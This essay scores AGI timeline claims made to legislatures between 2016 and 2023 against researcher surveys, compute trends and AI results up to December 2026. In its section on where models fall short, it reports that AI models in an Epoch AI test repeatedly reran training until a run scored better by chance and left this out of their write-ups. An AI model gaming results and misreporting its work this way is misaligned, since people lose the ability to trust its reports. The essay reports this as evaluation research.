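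Wide ranges also protect witnesses from unfair verdicts, but they make testimony less informative. Brockman's 2018 statement that "we can't confidently rule it out" would be consistent with a forecast of 2% or 60%, so being right required little foresight. His 2016 range of "ten to a hundred years" deserves more credit because it could have proved wrong. Altman's "I'm not sure" made no testable prediction, so it was of little use to senators.

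Numbers in the testimony would have made disagreements clearer, though people can still interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that this figure was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

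### Are the forecasts good enough to judge by?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, and another is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Failing both, forecasters can offer a personal judgement backed by a record of earlier successes. Human extinction by AI has no close precedent and no trusted theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that success in forecasting elections shows an ability to forecast it.

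They mainly criticise forecasts of extinction, and are more favourable towards forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record. But two of their points apply to the forecasts used for comparison here. They think combined figures from surveys of many researchers are misleading, because most of those researchers may share the same bias, and that policymakers should ignore such figures. They also complain that AGI has no agreed definition, and that forecasting sites make it measurable by reducing it to things like exam results, which are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

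Both points have merit. The researchers' dates for HLMI and full automation of labour are more than 60 years apart, which suggests that their answers are weak evidence. Formal models are no more reliable. Grace and colleagues list models whose median dates for general or transformative AI range from 2052 to after the year 3000. Comstock would seem too cautious if judged by the latest of these dates.

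Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around a trillion forecasts, scored with the Brier method, to expose someone who never gives a probability below 1%. This is a serious problem for forecasts of tiny risks, but the claims here mostly concern chances between 4% and 90%, where errors show up much sooner. About 80 independent questions would usually be enough to tell a forecaster who says 10% from one who correctly says 26%. AGI can supply only one question, but surveys contain dozens of smaller milestones.

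The surveys do not need to be accurate for this comparison, because they show what a well-informed person could have known about expert opinion at the time of the testimony. If they are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, nobody had good grounds for certainty about AGI, and flat claims such as "decades away" are harder to defend. The objection weakens the favourable verdicts more, because agreeing with a poor forecast is not much of an achievement. It also weakens the verdict on Bengio, who may have had better reasons for his view than the average respondent.

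A witness with inside knowledge could justifiably ignore the surveys, but Jennings relied on the fact that nobody knew how to build general AI. Most survey respondents knew that too, and still gave general AI a substantial chance. A witness who disagrees this much with colleagues should explain to legislators what the colleagues have missed.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus. According to a summary posted with it, the reply argues that stated probabilities make it possible to track who is consistently right about AI progress. In the testimony, for example, readers can check Cotton-Barratt's numbers against later events with little argument, but they could dispute what Jennings meant by "an extremely long way away."

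### Commercial interest

AI companies gain when people believe AGI is near, because that belief attracts investors, staff and political attention. If this incentive shaped their testimony, their claims should tend to give earlier dates than the forecasts. Of the four company claims that can be judged, one was earlier than the forecasts, one was later and two were consistent with them. Altman gave no date, although OpenAI stood to gain as much as anyone.

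Four claims are too few to settle the question. Even if all four had been early, that result would occur by chance one time in 16, assuming early and late claims were equally likely. Interests are also hard to determine. OpenAI was a nonprofit when Brockman testified in 2018, but Comstock introduced him as an investor in more than 30 start-ups. And a company worried about regulation might prefer legislators to think AGI was far off, so almost any date could be attributed to self-interest.

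People without a company to promote, including Bengio and Blumenthal, also made early claims. In the 2023 survey, most differences in researchers' backgrounds were not significantly linked to the dates they gave for HLMI. This is evidence against the idea that working in industry by itself leads people to give short timelines, but the respondents were anonymous and had nothing to sell to their readers.

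Company witnesses who expect AGI sooner may do so because they know more, since people who run the largest experiments see the results first. Brockman told the 2018 hearing that OpenAI's latest game-playing system had needed about 10,000 machines, and that it was unclear how university researchers could get access to such resources. To separate knowledge from salesmanship, one would need to compare executives' testimony with what they told colleagues at the time, or with forecasts they made before they had a stake in the answer, and hearing transcripts contain neither.

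## Predictions whose dates have passed

Most timeline claims made to legislatures name distant dates or none, but a few can now be checked because their dates have passed. Greg Brockman told the House in June 2018 that OpenAI expected the computing used in the largest AI training runs to keep doubling every three and a half months for five more years. By June 2023, growth had fallen short of that forecast by a factor of at least 45.

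### Brockman's computing forecast

Five years, or 60 months, allows about 17.1 doublings at Brockman's rate, which would multiply the starting amount by about 145,000. He plainly meant growth on this scale, since he compared it to a phone battery's life growing to 100 million years, a similar increase. In the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he also spoke of "about ten orders of magnitude" over the decade, or ten billion times.

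AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, had the largest known training run at the time of the hearing. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) put the run at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. Brockman's forecast therefore implied a run of about 2.3 × 10^28 operations by mid-2023.

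The largest known training run by then was GPT-4's, which used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. That was about 125 times AlphaGo Zero's total, but less than a thousandth of what the forecast implied. In Brockman's battery comparison, the battery would last 100,000 years instead of 100 million.

This comparison is harsh on Brockman because AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its day. Most of its computing went into simulating games to generate data, and Epoch AI prefers to leave it out when measuring the trend. The group's summary figure for recent growth is four to five times a year, or between 1,000 and 3,000 times over five years. The table shows how much the result depends on whether AlphaGo Zero is included.

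| Basis | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman's forecast | 10.8 times | 145,000 times |
| Epoch AI, leading language models since 2020 | 5 times | 3,100 times |
| Epoch AI, largest models after 2018, without the AlphaGo programs | 4.2 times | 1,300 times |
| Epoch AI, largest models after 2018, with the AlphaGo programs | 3.3 times | 390 times |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 | 2.6 times | 125 times |
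| Moore's law, doubling every 18 months | 1.6 times | 10 times |

The forecast was wrong on every measure. GPT-4's total is an estimate, but the forecast could be right only if someone had kept secret a training run a thousand times larger.

A forecast based on Moore's law would also have been badly wrong. Brockman predicted 17 doublings, while Moore's law implied three. Epoch AI's summary figure implies 10 to 12, slightly closer to Brockman's prediction. The increase from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 was seven doublings, which is closer to Moore's law.

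Brockman was also overconfident by the standard of the time. His evidence came from a more careful study that OpenAI had published the month before the hearing. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* said that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue "in the short term", and that past trends could not show how long it would last. Brockman testified that "we expect this to continue for the next five years".

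### Why growth slowed

Brockman's forecast was too high partly because of how OpenAI measured past growth. OpenAI got its 300,000-fold increase by comparing AlexNet, an image-recognition program, with AlphaGo Zero, so its end point was an exceptional run. Epoch AI looked at the ten largest models at each date and found growth of 6.9 times a year from 2010 to June 2020. Five years at that rate gives about a 16,000-fold increase, a ninth of Brockman's figure. The remaining gap, roughly a factor of 12 on Epoch AI's preferred trend, reflects a real slowdown.

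Cost was the most predictable reason for the slowdown in training compute growth. According to OpenAI's study, growth had come mainly from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs then cost a few million dollars. OpenAI compared this with the trillion dollars the world spends on hardware each year and concluded that absolute limits were "far away". But if compute grew tenfold each year, the hardware cost would rise from a few million dollars to a trillion in five or six years, unless prices fell quickly.

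Carey made a similar calculation two weeks after the hearing. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. At that limit, private developers could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent 1% of national income on one experiment, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. In a footnote, Carey called Brockman's five-year forecast "a bold prediction". The subcommittees did not have this analysis at the hearing, but it required only published prices and budgets.

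*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), projected the cost of continuing OpenAI's compute trend at then-current prices. A model on the trend would cost about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP less than a year later than that.

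Actual spending was far lower than Brockman predicted. In July 2023, a month after his five-year period ended, Yoshua Bengio spoke of "the hundred million cost" of training a large model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. The cost of the most computing-intensive training runs had still grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or about 80-fold over five years, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024).

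Matching Brockman's rate would also have required more chips than developers could obtain or manage. Epoch AI found that in a typical year after 2018, the largest training runs used about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, lasted 1.5 times as long, and ran on chips 1.4 times as fast. With the same gains in time and speed, developers would have needed five times as many chips every year to match Brockman's rate, or about 3,000 times as many after five years. At the actual rate, they would use about 14 times as many after five years. Lohn and Musser add that thousands of processors working on one model have to exchange data constantly, and the resulting congestion is hard to manage.

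The slowdown began almost as soon as Brockman testified. The forecast required between six and seven doublings in the two years after the hearing, but GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, used only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser nevertheless described the old trend as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. That description is generous, because by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computing the trend implied for its release date.

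Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the timing is that AI experiments before about 2018 were small compared with the computing already available, so researchers could enlarge them quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond a certain size, they needed big dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build. If this is right, Brockman treated the fast growth of a catch-up period as permanent.

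### Why the cautious conclusion survived

The failure of the computing forecast did not refute Brockman's conclusion about AGI that "we can't confidently rule it out". That conclusion required only a small chance that more computing and better algorithms would be enough. A 145,000-fold increase in computing would have raised that chance, but a smaller increase did not reduce it to zero.

The growth in computing power that did occur also had large effects. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from making them larger. This supports Brockman's claim that more computing power would make AI more capable, which looked like the weakest step in his argument in 2018, but it does not show that computing power alone leads to AGI.

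When exponential growth slows, a given level of computing usually still arrives, but later. Carey considered how much computing it would take to simulate a human brain for 18 years, one rough guess at what a machine might need to learn as much as an adult. The median estimate was about 6 × 10^26 operations, which OpenAI's trend would have reached by early 2022. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a run close to the milestone came about three and a half years later than the trend implied. The milestone is very uncertain, because estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain differ by a factor of hundreds of billions.

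In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the computing power used to train leading language models was growing fivefold each year. If that rate continues from Grok 4, models will not reach the level that Brockman's forecast implied for mid-2023 until around the end of 2027.

Brockman declined to rule out AGI by 2023 when he spoke to the House. If he had given a probability instead, he should have lowered it by 2020, when the largest training runs were already far behind his forecast. His actual conclusion was too vague to need revision, so members had no estimate to update.

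### Amodei's biological warning

In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned the Senate of "a substantial risk" that by July 2026 AI systems would be able to supply all the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks. The hearing record contains no evidence about whether the systems of 2025 and 2026 had this ability.

Even a clear answer would only partly test Amodei's forecast, because he described the risk without giving a number. If "substantial" meant 20%, he thought AI would probably still be unable to do this. His Brier score would then be 0.04, which is very good, if AI could not do it, and 0.64, which is poor, if it could. His later phrase, "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", implies a probability above 50%, so he would score better if AI could do it. A committee that wanted to hold him to the forecast needed to ask which he meant.

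It also matters who tests the systems. Amodei told the senators that it is hard to tell whether an AI system is dangerous by talking to it, and that a test can seem reliable and later turn out not to be. Richard Blumenthal recalled hearing that one company had used graduate students for work that Anthropic gave to leading biosecurity experts. If inexperienced testers find nothing, the system may be harmless, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions.

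A public model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it, so a fair test of Amodei's claim would have to examine the model without its safeguards. A developer's decision to add safeguards is weaker evidence than such a test, because the developer may add them before it knows whether they are necessary. Government evaluators have less commercial interest in the answer, but they have good reasons to keep the details secret.

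The absence of an attack would be only weak evidence that AI can't supply the missing knowledge, because an attacker needs more than knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large attack in a given year is 5% if AI can supply that knowledge and 1% if it can't. Someone who starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely should still put the chance that AI can supply it at 49% after a year without an attack.

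Amodei's warning about consequences was also conditional. He told Josh Hawley that "we're going to have a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people could do with AI systems, so a year without serious harm could mean that the restraints worked. He also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a developer who controls a model can monitor its use, change what it will do and cut off a user, but can't do this once others can download the model. The same ability could therefore be much more dangerous in a model that anyone can copy.

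### Other dates that have come due

Blumenthal's remark that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" implied a date of about July 2025, which was too early. In spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, a less demanding milestone than superhuman AI.

Two members at the 2018 House hearing made dated claims unrelated to AGI. Randy Weber, the Texas Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, said the Department of Energy expected to have exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations a second, by 2021. In the June 2021 ranking that Lohn and Musser cite, the world's fastest machine ran at less than half that speed. Weber's date was probably too early, although the ranking doesn't cover the last six months of the year.

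Marc Veasey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited a forecast by the research company Gartner that AI would generate 2.3 million jobs by 2020. The forecast gave a number and a date, but it is very hard to score because someone would have to decide which jobs AI had created. Persons testified at the same hearing that "nobody really knows the impact" of AI on employment, and that experts wanted the government to collect new data on it.

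None of these claims clearly underestimated the pace of progress, but some advice written for policymakers outside the hearings may have. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that computing would stop growing at its old rate, but they also expected researchers to turn from "brute-force" methods towards more specialised ones. Fourteen months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which took nearly 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-3. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* similarly suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, but the computing used to train leading language models kept growing about fivefold a year.

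Few predictions made at the hearings have been shown to underestimate the pace of change, partly because predictions of slow change usually take longer to test. A claim that something will happen within five years can be proved wrong once five years have passed, but a claim that it is decades away can be proved wrong that soon only if it has already happened. The first claims whose dates have passed therefore come mostly from witnesses who expected rapid change, and counting their misses in 2026 makes them look worse than witnesses whose dates fall in the 2030s or later.

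## How the "decades away" claims look in December 2026

The dates implied by the 2016 to 2018 claims that human-level AI was decades away have not yet arrived. The 20-year period given by John Holdren and Megan Smith of the White House ends in October 2036. Barbara Comstock and Tim Persons spoke to the House in June 2018, so the "decades" they predicted run until at least June 2038. The first sceptical date to arrive will be July 2028, five years after Haniyeh Mahmoudian said that human-level AI was "obviously not five years" away.

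A claim that general AI is decades away can't be confirmed until those decades have passed, though it could be refuted sooner. Until then, readers can check whether existing systems already fit a witness's description of general AI and whether the witness's reasons have held up. Current forecasts also show whether expected arrival dates have moved earlier or later.

### What current systems can do

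The Register reported that Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon compared the AI systems of the day to "idiot savants" at a Senate hearing in 2016. Comstock made a similar point in 2018, describing a machine that excels at poker but could not parallel park a car. Both were right about the systems they knew. The leading models of late 2026 are also uneven, but a single model can write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle.

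The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long skilled people take to do them. It uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028, just after Mahmoudian's five years run out.

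The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

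The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but not the progress since March 2025, which came in the range where difficulty rises faster with task length.

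The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with the "decades away" claims. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settles a problem related to P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, djbinder lists 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

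In 2018, Jaime Carbonell said that AI could not adapt to something new, and that engineers would have to retrain car-driving software from scratch before it could drive a truck. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with unfamiliar interactive puzzles, which are much simpler than driving a truck in traffic. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of it and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 30-point gap between the setups suggests that the software around the model still matters a good deal.

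Persons doubted a rapid arrival partly because nobody had properly defined intelligence, and Nick Jennings told the Commons that "we just do not know how to do it". Researchers still argue over the definition, but AI systems have improved without an agreed definition or theory of intelligence. The two men's dates may still prove right, but their reasons look weaker than they did then.

### Where they fall short

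Models are weakest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Developers train them by rewarding success, which works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can verify the result, but less well for choosing a research direction. In one of METR's newer tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

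Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new training method. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, and compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

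Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. Newer models that already knew the human method still did not fully match it.

One invention is a small sample. It was also a hard test, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have come up with it either. The misleading write-ups are more informative, because they mean a person has to check everything such a system reports.

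Results on ordinary office work are similar. Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would an employee's. The best two models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models met the employee standard. A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job, since a person may have to redo a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements.

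Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay the autumn 2028 date by only about a year and a half. A more serious finding is that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but the gap will widen if this continues.

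### Brockman's definition

Greg Brockman told the House in 2018 that AGI meant "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the best of the witnesses' definitions to test because work is easier to observe than intelligence.

The phrase is ambiguous and caused some confusion at the hearing. Randy Weber, who chaired the energy subcommittee, seems to have taken it to mean the most valuable kinds of work, rather than most of the work that has value. Asked to define it, Brockman mentioned starting companies and other "very high intellectual work", then cleaning up disaster sites, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. AI has made a lot of progress on Weber's reading, since advanced mathematics and software are surely high intellectual work, but they are a small part of the economy, which is what matters on the reading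 OpenAI intended.

Fei-Fei Li gave the same members an example of what the rest involves. She had just spent days in intensive care with her mother, and said that a nurse there does hundreds of different tasks in a shift. She thought AI could help with charting, which keeps nurses typing when they could be with patients, but found it "very hard to imagine" machines replacing the entire profession. She gave no date. Although a model can now finish 27 hours of programming, it cannot do physical tasks such as turning a patient over in bed, and nothing since has contradicted her.

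The METR results, the ARC puzzles and the proofs involve no physical work, so they are not evidence that AI can do the physical work required at Brockman's disaster sites. However, the definition requires AI to outperform people only at "most" work. If desk work makes up more than half of all economic value, a system with no body could meet the definition by outperforming people at nearly all desk work. Epoch AI's tests of office work suggest that the models cannot do this, and their reports need so much checking that calling them "highly autonomous" is generous.

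Brockman's definition, machines that outperform people at most paid work, has not been met. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the definition concerns what systems can do, and employers take years to reorganise around a new technology. But the effects of such machines would be hard to miss in the statistics for long.

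Other witnesses set easier or harder tests.

| Definition | Who used it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many abilities, with some improvisation | Greg Brockman, 2016 | Met |
| Intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks | Barbara Comstock, 2018 | Met |
| Equal to or better than people at most cognitive tasks | Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | Partly met |
| Equal to or beyond human intelligence | Tim Persons, 2018 | Partly met: ahead in mathematics, behind in judgement |
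| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Greg Brockman, 2018 | Unmet |
| Human level in almost all domains | Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2016 | Unmet |
| Any intellectual task a person can do | Huw Price, 2016 | Unmet |
| At least as advanced as a person across all cognitive tasks | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Unmet |
| Equal to or better than people in every relevant dimension | Stuart Russell, 2023 | Unmet |

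Comstock's claim was about machines with human intelligence, a harder standard than her formal definition. The second row shows that definition being met more than eleven years before the earliest date that "decades" allows, so it would be unfair to count that row against her.

Bengio's definition is the closest call. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says AI is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick notes that this standard excludes dealing with the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Bengio's "most cognitive tasks" covers some of what Mollick leaves out, such as negotiating in person or teaching a class.

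### What forecasters expect now

On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He defines this as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or by late 2029 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Hassabis means something harder to achieve, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" would check whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

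Both men have a commercial interest in short timelines, but their kind of forecast has a decent recent record. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Someone who had assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done well. Stretching Hassabis's estimate in the same proportion gives late 2035 at the latest, a year before Holdren and Smith's deadline. (A discount that worked for six-month promises may be too small for a three-year one.)

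*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website *AI Forecast Ledger*, gives a less flattering picture. As of September 2026, it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are presumably bolder than average, so its count is weak evidence about company forecasts in general. It is relevant to Musk, whose estimate of "five to six years" Ro Khanna relayed to the House in 2023.

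The case for taking short timelines seriously rests partly on AI's contribution to its own development. METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check the finding properly.

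Many experts expect a much longer wait. The median date on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was still 2050 in spring 2026, though the panel answered before the autumn's proofs. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the 475 researchers in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That result is nearly two years old and concerns method rather than timing, since new ideas could arrive soon. Metaculus's median for its general AI question is April 2030, close to the company leaders' forecasts.

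### Rescoring "decades away"

The passage of time has helped Comstock. In 2018, the available survey of AI researchers implied a 26% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2038. More than ten years of that forecast have now gone by without HLMI. On the same curve, with no other news, the chance of its arriving by June 2038 falls to

1 − exp[−(22/62)^1.17 + (10.5/62)^1.17] ≈ 16%

where 22 and 10.5 are the years from the survey to 2038 and to now.

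The other news has raised the chance again, though estimates of how much differ. The table shows the expected Brier scores of three statements from 2018 under each current view. The 10% column uses the generous reading of Comstock's sentence.

| Current view | Chance by June 2038 | "Decades away", as 0% | "Decades away", as 10% | The 2016 survey's 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, updated only for time passed | 16% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
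| Expert panel, spring 2026 | About 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | At least 50% | At least 0.50 | At least 0.41 | At least 0.31 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | At least 65% | At least 0.65 | At least 0.53 | At least 0.38 |

Read generously, Comstock's claim implies a 10% chance, compared with 26% in the survey, so hers is the more accurate figure only if the true chance is below 18%. The expert panel's estimate is almost exactly 18%, so by that estimate she did about as well as the surveyed researchers, though by Legg's she did much worse.

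Legg's row is probably the better comparison for Comstock's claim, because Comstock spoke of machines with human intelligence. Those are closer to Minimal AGI than to the panel's milestone, a system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work. "Decades away" therefore looks weaker than it did in 2018, though a careful person could still defend "unlikely".

### Late, early or still open

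A claim looks too late if even the expert panel, whose forecast is the most sceptical of these, thinks AGI more likely than not by the date the claim implies. The panel's probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, after allowing for the chance that AGI never comes. A claim leans late if Metaculus and the company leaders expect AGI before the implied date but the panel does not.

| Year | Speaker | Role | Date implied | December 2026 |
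|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Nick Jennings | Academic | After about 2076 | Looks too late, if about human-level AI |
| 2016 | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Academic | Even odds by 2040 to 2050 | Open |
| 2016 | Huw Price | Academic | Well within this century | On course |
| 2016 | John Holdren and Megan Smith | Officials | After October 2036 | Leans late |
| 2016 | National Science and Technology Council's committee | Officials | After October 2036 | Leans late |
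| 2016 | Greg Brockman | Developer | 2026 to 2116 | On course |
| 2018 | Barbara Comstock | Legislator | After June 2038 | Leans late |
| 2018 | Tim Persons | Official | Probably after June 2038 | Leans late, but hedged |
| 2023 | Gary Marcus | Academic | About 2073 | Looks too late, if a forecast at all |
| 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | Academic | 2026 to 2043 | Open; stronger than in 2023 |
| 2023 | Haniyeh Mahmoudian | Software company | After July 2028 | Open |
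| 2023 | Elon Musk, relayed by Ro Khanna | Developer | 2028 to 2029 | Open |
| 2023 | Richard Blumenthal | Legislator | About 2025 | Too early |

Every official leaned toward a late date, as did everyone who spoke to Congress in 2018 except Brockman, who gave no date. But all the officials spoke in 2016 or 2018, before the recent progress, so the table can't show whether their late dates are explained by their job or by the year they spoke. Academics gave dates across the whole range. Jennings and Bengio were both eminent computer scientists, but the dates each gave barely overlap with what the other thought possible.

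The assessment of Bengio's range has changed the most. It was overconfident by the standard of the 2022 survey, but Metaculus forecasters and Hassabis now place AGI well inside it. He now looks perceptive, though this does not prove that the evidence he gave senators in 2023 justified his confidence.

Mahmoudian's "obviously not five years" is the next claim that can be checked, in July 2028. If Legg is right about Minimal AGI, the claim will probably turn out to be wrong, at least on a definition that leaves out physical work. Khanna did not define what Musk meant by human-level AI, so both sides may still claim to have been right.

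### The hindsight objection

In December 2026 it is easy to judge the people of 2018, including Persons, too harshly, because we now know which of that year's trends continued. His word "unlikely" fitted the survey's 26%, and events with a 26% chance happen about one time in four. If AGI arrives in 2030, he will have favored the outcome that didn't happen, as sensible forecasters regularly do, but that won't make his statement unreasonable.

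Taken literally, "we are decades away" rules out an earlier arrival, so bad luck can't excuse the claim if it proves wrong. Comstock's certainty was open to criticism even when she spoke, because a published survey already contradicted it. The same is true of Jennings's, if he meant human-level AI.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of definition. Readers can judge Comstock wrong by using her loose wording about "a range of cognitive tasks", or right by requiring robots that clean up disaster sites, which was Brockman's example. Judging each speaker by the event they described at the time mostly prevents readers from choosing a definition to suit their verdict, except with speakers like Jennings, who left the event unclear.

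Whether AGI arrives by 2038 will only partly show whose forecast was better, and its arrival would be stronger evidence than its absence. If one person gave a 10% chance of AGI by then and another gave 40%, its arrival would be four times as likely on the second person's view as on the first's, which is fairly strong evidence for the second. Its absence would be only 1.5 times as likely on the first person's view as on the second's (90% against 60%).
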